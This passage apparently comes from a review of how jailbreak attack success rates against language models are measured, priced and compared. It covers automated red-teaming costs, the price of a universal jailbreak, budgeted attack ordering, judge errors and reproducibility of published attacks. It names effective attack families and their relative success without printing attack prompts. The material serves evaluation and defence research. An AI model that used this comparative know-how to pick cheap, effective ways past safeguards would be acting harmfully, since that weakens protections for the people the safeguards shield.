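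Gautam and colleagues ran the system against GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 3 in a standard run, and against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini in a frontier run.

| | Standard run | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | $0.70 | $2.57 |
| Target | $18.30 | $17.90 |
| Three judges | $22.01 | $54.04 |
| Embeddings | $0.06 | $0.28 |
| Total | $41.07 | $74.78 |
| Attempts | 1,341 | 5,097 |
| Successes | 579 | 258 |
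| Cost per success | $0.07 | $0.29 |

The two runs cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. Judging accounted for 54% of the cost in the first run and 72% in the second, because three models read every prompt and response. An attempt cost 1.5 cents in the frontier run and 3.1 cents in the standard run, but successes were more than eight times rarer in the frontier run.

When the first two judges agree, the third can't change a majority vote. If the judges cost about the same, calling the third only to break ties could have saved up to $18 in the frontier run, although the agent would have had fewer explanations to learn from.

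The bill doesn't include the coding agent, which ran for 186 cycles. If the agent cost an average of 62 cents per cycle, the total would be double the bill. Gautam and colleagues also estimated token counts from text length and used GPT-4o's price for two models that had no public price.

### Discovery and reuse

Most of the $116 goes to finding successful prompts, which only has to be done once. Gautam and colleagues selected 200 of these prompts from each run, and sending such a set to another model costs only $1 to $3.

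The low price covers only a fixed benchmark, so a developer who wants to test a new model against an attacker that adapts to it has to pay for discovery again. The standard set succeeded on 88% of attempts against GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to its original targets, but on only 21% against Grok 4 and 3% against GPT-5.2. The frontier set did better against the last two, at 44.5% and 8.5%.

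A prompt that worked once may also fail the next time. When Gautam and colleagues replayed the frontier prompts, about 29% worked on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. Dividing the frontier run's 29 cents by these rates gives roughly $0.67 to $1 for each success that recurs on a second try.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose half the goals yield with probability 0.2 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.001. After N independent attempts, the expected ASR per goal is

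½ × (1 − 0.8^N) + ½ × (1 − 0.999^N)

The table assumes that the attacker stops working on a goal once it succeeds.

| Limit per goal | ASR per goal | Average attempts per goal | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 12.4 | 25 |
| 200 | 59% | 93.2 | 158 |

The first 20 attempts reach nearly all the easy goals and almost none of the hard ones. Raising the limit to 200 adds only nine percentage points to the share of goals reached, and each extra success takes about 930 attempts. The average success rate of about 0.1 per attempt hides this difference, because if every goal had that rate, 88% would be reached within 20 attempts.

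Real goals can be just as uneven in difficulty. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 goals against a small model protected by a classifier. About 4.4% of attempts succeeded, all of them on the same ten goals. If the goals had been equally hard, attempts on about 99 of them would have succeeded at least once.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured much longer runs on 159 HarmBench goals. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the letters of a request achieved 83.3% of goals in 200 attempts and 92.6% in 1,000. An attack using a trained suffix generator rose from 66.9% to 75.2% over the same range.

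Feng and colleagues explain these curves by the spread of success rates across goals, which they model with a beta distribution. For large numbers of attempts, this gives

share unreached after N attempts = share unreached after n attempts × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many goals have success rates close to zero. The figures for the first attack imply an α of about 0.5, so making five times as many attempts multiplies the unreached share by (1/5)^0.5, or 0.45, reducing it from 16.7% to about 7.4%. For the second attack, α is about 0.18, so the same increase reaches only a quarter of the remaining goals.

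The formula can also save money. From 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Extrapolating directly from each goal's measured rate gave an error of 12 points, because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. The prediction needs 15,900 attempts in total instead of 159,000.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the shape of the curve and models the spread of success rates with a log-normal distribution instead. Two such models can agree over the measured range but differ beyond it, so a forecast for a million attempts would be much less certain than one for a thousand. Also, if a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, goals that the target never actually answers would look exactly like the hard goals in the example.

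Returns also diminish with much smaller budgets. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts per goal reached every goal on Qwen3-8B and 96% on Llama 3.1 70B, and doubling the limit added little. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports an average ASR of 84.4% on five open models with at most ten target calls per goal, and 86.8% with 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the ASR rose from 14% with five calls to 31% with 40.

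The curve for the open models is much flatter than Claude's, mainly because few goals remain unachieved. If the attacker stops at the first success, only about 15% of goals on the open models use the extra calls, compared with more than two-thirds on Claude. By a rough calculation, an extra success takes a similar number of calls on both, about 180 on the open models and 160 on Claude.

### Ordering attacks under a small budget

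The order of attacks matters when a tester can make only a few attempts per goal. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) compares ways to order a library of 30 published attacks when each goal gets at most five attempts. The simplest method ranks the attacks by their success rates on 50 other requests. The other methods also have GPT-4o reorder the attacks for each goal based on their descriptions, use feedback from earlier goals in the same test, or do both.

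The table gives the share of 100 goals reached on GPT-5.2, with and without Llama Guard as an added defence.

| Basis for the order | First attempt | Within five | First attempt, Llama Guard | Within five, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 36% | 77% | 3% | 19% |
| Past rates and guidance | 39% | 79% | 5% | 28% |
| Past rates and feedback | 43.2% | 77.6% | 5.4% | 25.4% |
| All three | 44% | 79.8% | 14% | 34.6% |

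Past success rates helped most when nothing had changed since the tester measured them. Without those rates, a random order reached 19% of goals within five attempts on the undefended GPT-5.2. Guidance alone reached 55% and feedback alone reached 64%, so each made up for much of the missing information.

Adding Llama Guard made past success rates misleading. The attack with the best record fell out of the top ten, and the one in seventh place became the most effective. Guidance and feedback helped much more in this setting, especially together. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an easier target, using past success rates alone achieved 92% of goals on the first attempt. Adding feedback through Thompson sampling lowered this to 86.2% because the method sometimes tries less promising attacks.

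Whether guidance is worth using depends on the unit used to measure effort. On the undefended GPT-5.2, GPT-4o used about 11,900 tokens per goal to order the attacks, and the attacks themselves used 2,446 with all three sources of information. Past rates with feedback used 2,426 attack tokens and needed no scheduling model. Feedback was therefore the more efficient choice there, since adding guidance gained only about two more goals in a hundred.

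With Llama Guard, the combination of all three used about 65,000 tokens per success, compared with 45,500 for past rates and feedback. But the provider had cached about 90% of the scheduler's input, because it was repeated text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the combination costs the equivalent of about 37,600 full-price tokens per success, which makes it cheaper.

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

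A method that works on almost any request is more useful to a malicious user than a single success. *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the price of finding such a "universal" jailbreak. A jailbreak counts as universal if one combination of techniques succeeds on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

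The testers drew 1,000 random combinations from 67 techniques, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They tested the models in June and July 2026.

| Target | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by an expert | Average price by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

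These prices are for a jailbreak in any of the five areas. Finding one in a particular area costs more. On Grok, it costs between $102 and $206, except in biology, where random search found none.

The estimate assumes that the attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Combinations that pass get another 95 requests, for a full test of 103. If a tenth of combinations pass, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per combination instead of 103. Without this screening, the median price across the five areas rises from $164 to $925 on Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 on Gemini.

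The price also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's techniques, test requests and software, so someone starting from nothing would pay more. A skilled attacker might need far fewer attempts, since 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The formula leaves out the expert's time and the risk that the provider notices hundreds of dangerous requests and closes the account.

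The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of them work, so finding one that does would take more than about 330 tries on average. Testing more combinations without success would raise the bound even if the model stayed the same. The same figure appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it doesn't show whether one of these models is harder to break than another.

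The bound applies only to fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the target's replies because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. It notes that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. An adaptive attacker might therefore break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,200, or might spend far more and still fail.

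### What stops a search

To compare AutoRISE with the older AutoDAN-Turbo, Gautam and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo for two rounds per request instead of its usual 150, because even two rounds took about five hours per target. At that rate, 150 rounds would have taken about 375 hours. AutoDAN-Turbo's scores from these short runs are therefore weak evidence of what the full method could do.

The services that run the models also impose limits, which more money doesn't necessarily remove. In one AutoRISE experiment, the agent shortened the attacks and sent more requests at once, which more than doubled the number of attempts per cycle. When it raised the batch size again, from 24 to 32, the judges' content filters returned many errors and the measured success rate collapsed. A tester who saw only that rate might have thought the target had become safer. Limits on requests per minute can also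 make a run take days, even if every call is free.

Human review can cost more than all the model calls. Spending two minutes checking each of AutoRISE's 837 successes, at $30 an hour, would take 28 hours and cost $837, about seven times the reported bill. For the leaderboard, five people labelled 600 responses, a second annotator relabelled a fifth of them, and reviewers re-examined 84 disagreements with the automated judges. Two subject experts also rated each of 180 technical requests. Cheaper tokens don't reduce this work, and finding more candidate failures adds to it.

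A target that is harder to break raises the cost per success even if prices and service limits stay the same. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running the same attacks before and after training a model to look for signs of manipulation in a conversation. With at most ten attempts per goal, AutoDAN-Turbo's ASR on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90.8% to 38.3%, and the average number of attempts per goal rose from 3.5 to 8.0. The number of attempts per success therefore rose from 3.9 to 20.9. On Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3.5 to 55.

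Across seven multi-turn attacks on Llama, the training raised the cost per success by a factor of 3.1 to 122. The highest figure is based on only two successes in 120 goals, so two more would have roughly halved it.

A higher cost per success can also mean that the attacker is using the wrong strategy. In AutoRISE's frontier run, the original techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, and adjusting them for dozens of cycles didn't help. After about 100 cycles, the agent began developing two other types of attack, one based on encoding and one on long series of examples, and the success rate rose to 10% to 17%. The targets were the same throughout, so a tester who had stopped at cycle 100 would have overestimated the cost of breaking them.

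## When attack success rates can be compared

People usually use attack success rates (ASRs) to conclude either that one pipeline is a better attack than another because its ASR is higher, or that one model is safer than another because its ASR is lower. Both conclusions need the same five things to match.

| What has to match | How a mismatch creates a false difference |
|---|---|
| Goals | One attack or model faced easier requests |
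| Definition of success | One tester counted any reply that wasn't a refusal, the other only useful answers |
| Number of tries | One attack had 50 chances per goal, the other had one |
| Judge accuracy | The judge wrongly flagged more responses to one attack, or from one model |
| Effort in adapting to the target | The tester tuned the attack on model Y and reused it on model X |

The prompts themselves don't have to match. If one of the five differs, the conclusion may still be true, but the two ASRs don't establish it.

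### Conceptual coherence and measurement validity

In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). They treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues and how the attack is run, including the number of tries. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured ASR accurately estimates its own probability.

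Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. Comparing attack success rates is incoherent in the same way if the number of tries, the adaptation or the definition of success differs. Judging errors make the comparison invalid, as do test requests that don't represent the intended goals.

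Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, which sends plain requests under many different sampling settings, reported an ASR of 89% for it and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The gradient method got one response per goal. Generation Exploitation got eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a classifier picked the most promising one. If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A closer comparison would have given the gradient method 392 tries too, using the suffixes it had produced during its search.

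Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the sampling settings themselves made attacks more effective. The ASR for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of goals reached within 49 responses rose with the temperature. To see how both can happen, suppose that at a low temperature a response reaches one goal 40% of the time and never reaches another, while at a high temperature it reaches each goal 20% of the time. The average for one response is 20% at both temperatures, but 49 responses reach only one goal at the low temperature and almost certainly reach both at the high one.

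An elaborate attack can also look better than it is when it gets more tries than the baseline. A survey of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 tries per goal but gave the plain requests only one, for a baseline success rate of 31% on Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the baseline rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the survey had reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used slightly different judges, and such a high temperature produces a lot of incoherent text that a judge may misread. But when Nguyen and colleagues sent plain requests to the same model 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the requests still succeeded on about 42% of the goals according to an informal reading, up from none with one response per goal.

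### Invalid goals and uneven judges

The same survey reported an ASR above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with OpenAI's policy. One clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked only whether the model could do something, so a harmless "yes" could count as a successful attack. So if the ASR is higher for one kind of harm than for another, the reason may only be that the test requests for that harm were milder.

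A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. Suppose half of the attacks on each model succeed, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. On model X, it catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. On model Y, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The formula for judge errors then gives a measured ASR of 46% for X and 60% for Y.

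Changing the judge has reversed a published ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that a rule-based judge scored at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target model and each attack, which few studies do.

### Fair ASR

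In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to rankings when every attack gets the same number of target calls. They ran 11 black-box methods with at most 100 calls per goal. Three were sets of hand-written templates, one was Best-of-N, and seven used Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two GPT-OSS models and GPT-4o, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge.

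The table gives the ASR per goal on 100 JailbreakBench requests, averaged over the five targets, for the eight methods that don't rely on fixed templates.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
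| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it in a structured task, led at every budget, but the order of the other methods changed with the budget. PAIR was last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP was well ahead of Best-of-N with five calls, level with it at 30 and behind it at 100, although Best-of-N uses no attacker model. Two papers could therefore correctly rank TAP and Best-of-N in opposite orders if one stopped at five calls and the other at 100.

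Attacks that make the same number of target calls can require different amounts of work. To reach 60% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and about 17 attacker calls per goal, because it rewrites a prompt repeatedly before sending it. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls but about seven attacker calls. CodeAttack, a set of eight templates that present the request as code, averaged a 91.2% attack success rate with no attacker calls, but call counts leave out the effort of writing the templates.

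The rankings also depend on the attacker model. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen with Mistral 7B, Rainbow Teaming's success rate fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, putting it behind TAP, which fell only from 71.6% to 68.8%. Their confidence intervals account for variation across requests but not across repeated runs of the attacks, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

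### How far published attacks reproduce

A tester who compares attacks usually has to run someone else's method, and a faulty copy can make that method look weak. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read jailbreak papers, write each attack as code and check the code against the paper. They reproduced 30 attacks, matching each paper's target, goals and judge where they could.

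The reproduced ASRs were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and 12 of the 30 attacks were off by more than five. Reimplementing an attack can therefore change its ASR by about as much as a published five-point lead over a rival.

A one-sided correction also raises the average. Fang and colleagues gave a second round of repairs to attacks that scored more than ten points too low, but not to those that scored too high. Without those repairs, the average would have been roughly one and a half to two points below the published figures.

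On five attacks, the average ASR was 86.3% when the agents could read the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. Access to the code raised the ASR of one attack with a complicated multi-turn structure by 48.6 points. Researchers who reimplement a competing method from its description may therefore be comparing their own method with a faulty version of it.

Reproducing a published success rate shows that it is repeatable, but the rate still depends on the original judge and budget. Fang and colleagues therefore also ran all 30 attacks on ten targets with the same requests and the same GPT-4o judge. Even then, which kind of attack worked better depended on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's replies had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for those that sample many independent variants. On GPT-5.1, the first kind averaged 26.8% and the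 second 50.9%.

### Does each attack have its own natural budget?

Fang and colleagues did not equalise the attacks' budgets in that common test. They argue that each method has an intended operating point, and that a single limit on queries or tokens could turn it into a different method. They plotted each attack's ASR against the average number of tokens it used per request. PAIR and a game-theory attack called GTA had high ASRs but used far more tokens than the rest, while ReNeLLM and two attacks that use formal structures did about as well with far fewer.

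There is good evidence that equal budgets can distort a method. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, a nested-fiction template, with the rewriting attack on Vicuna. DeepInception got one response per goal and succeeded on 32%, while rewriting got up to 25 and succeeded on 64%. When they allowed each method five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The first comparison favoured rewriting by giving it more tries, but the equal budget cut it from five separate searches to one, so it lost its variety of starting points as well as its extra tries.

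*Fair ASR* has a similar weakness. Its settings for PAIR allow up to 100 attempts, each building on the previous reply, and list no parallel streams. PAIR's poor results at 100 calls may therefore be partly due to its tendency to repeat itself in long streams. AutoDAN-Turbo normally builds its library of strategies in advance, but He and colleagues count its warm-up calls toward the same budget.

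The defence of using the original settings holds for two purposes. One is checking whether a published result can be repeated. The other is choosing between complete tools, provided each ASR is reported with its full cost so that testers can compare the cost per success.

A comparison of success rates doesn't show that one attack idea is more effective than another if the winner simply had more tries. Many call limits are also less inherent to the method than they sound. Eight templates run out after eight calls, but PAIR could make more than 90 calls, and a plain request can be repeated 392 times as easily as once. The fairest comparison plots success against budget, with each method set up as well as possible for each budget.

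### Three Claude models

It is also difficult to infer from a lower ASR that a model is safer. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 requests, using TAP and a single persuasive rewording. An attempt here is one complete run of an attack on one request, however many prompts TAP tries. It counted as a success if at least four of five judges voted that it was.

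| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 looks much safer than Opus 4.8 under TAP, but the gap almost disappears among the attempts that each model answered. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes mainly from declining to reply. An empty reply still protects a company deploying the model, so the rate over all attempts is the relevant one for that company, as long as the empty replies are refusals and not technical faults. The rate over answered attempts is more useful for judging what happens once the model engages. But it compares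 different sets of requests, because each model's own replies determine which requests are counted, and the ones Fable 5 answered may have been unusually easy or hard to exploit.

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges' votes are enough to count an attack as successful, and a lower rate if three or more are needed.

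Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model, because Franco tested it months later, so some of its higher ASR may come from a better attacker. For TAP only, the program that picked out possible successes for the judges had also changed. The judges confirmed 94% of what the new program flagged for Fable 5.1, compared with 60% of what the old one flagged for Fable 5. The new program may therefore have been stricter and missed more real successes, which would make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is. Franco trusts the direction of the difference between the two Fable models more than its size. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

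### What a low ASR shows

A low attack success rate (ASR) can result from a weak attacker or a robust target. If half of all competent attacks would succeed against a target, but only one in ten of the attacker's prompts is competent, the ASR is 5% per attempt. The ASR is also 5% if all the attacker's prompts are competent but the target resists 95% of them.

The choice of attack can determine whether a model looks robust. He et al. tested several attacks on GPT-5 with at most 20 calls per goal and GPT-4o as the judge. Best-of-N succeeded on only 7% of goals, so a tester who ran nothing else might have called GPT-5 robust. ReNeLLM succeeded on 31%, CodeAttack on 33% and TAP on 50%. ReCode, their own combination of rewriting, random changes and code-like structure, succeeded on 85%.

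Averaging over many attacks doesn't solve this. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average ASR of the ten targets in *Jailbreak Foundry*, at 9%, and half of the 30 attacks never succeeded against it. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time, and an adversary would use that one. In *Fair ASR*, ReNeLLM succeeded on 97% of HarmBench goals against the same model within 100 calls.

Testing one version of an attack can also miss some of the target model's failures. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that other settings of PAIR succeeded on requests where its best single setting failed. If one setting succeeds on goals 1 to 4 out of ten and another succeeds on goals 4 to 6, the best single-setting ASR is 40%, but an adversary who tries both settings succeeds on 60% of the goals.

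Attacks developed on another model need a further check because they may fail only because they transfer poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), which covers image classifiers and visual question answering, divides the ASR of transferred attacks by the ASR of the same method when the attacks are developed directly on the target. If transferred attacks succeed 10% of the time and direct ones 12%, the ratio is 0.83 and the target resists the method either way. If direct attacks instead succeed 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.11 and the 10% success rate reflects poor transfer.

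A positive control runs the same attacker on a target known to be vulnerable, to check that the attacker works at all. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that a trained attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every undefended model, but almost never on three of the defended ones. Without the result on the undefended models, the failures on the defended ones could have been due to an ineffective attacker.

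An attack can pass this control and still be unsuited to a particular defence, as the prompt-injection results in *SecOPD* (2026) show. A simple adaptive attack succeeded 99.0% of the time on an undefended model but only 5.5% of the time on a version protected by a defence called Meta-SecAlign, so the defence looked strong. But PISmith, a stronger attacker that trains against its target, succeeded on 94.0% of test cases against the same defended model.

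The defence that *SecOPD* proposes held a separately trained PISmith attacker to an ASR of 9.0%. This is much better evidence of robustness, because the attacker had trained against that defence and the same method had beaten both the undefended model and a rival defence. But this result covers only one way of training an attacker. A low ASR is more convincing when more kinds of attacker, each adapted to the target, fail to raise it.

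### What a report should disclose

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both recommend details that a report should include. Together with the problems above, their advice suggests this minimum:

- the target's exact version, settings and surrounding safeguards, with the date of the test
- the number and source of the goals, and how the tester chose them
- what counts as a success, and whether the ASR is a share of goals, attempts or responses
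- the limit on tries, the stopping rule, and any calls made while developing the attack
- the attacker model, and how far the tester adapted the attack to this target
- the judge, its error rates for each target and attack, and whether it also guided the search
- the ASR for plain requests with the same number of tries
- for a low ASR, the same attacker's result on a weaker target, and the share of attempts that never reached the target or drew no answer

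A paper can state most of the conditions behind an attack success rate in a sentence or two. *Fair ASR*, for example, reports that TAP succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench's 200 standard goals against Llama 3.1 8B, within five calls per goal. The target ran at temperature 0, with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker and Llama Guard 4 as the judge. Best-of-N reached 43.5% under the same conditions but without an attacker model. With 200 goals, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points from the choice of goals alone, so TAP's 17-point lead is probably not due to chance. A reader still can't tell whether Llama Guard 4 makes the same mistakes on TAP's fluent prompts as on Best-of-N's scrambled ones.
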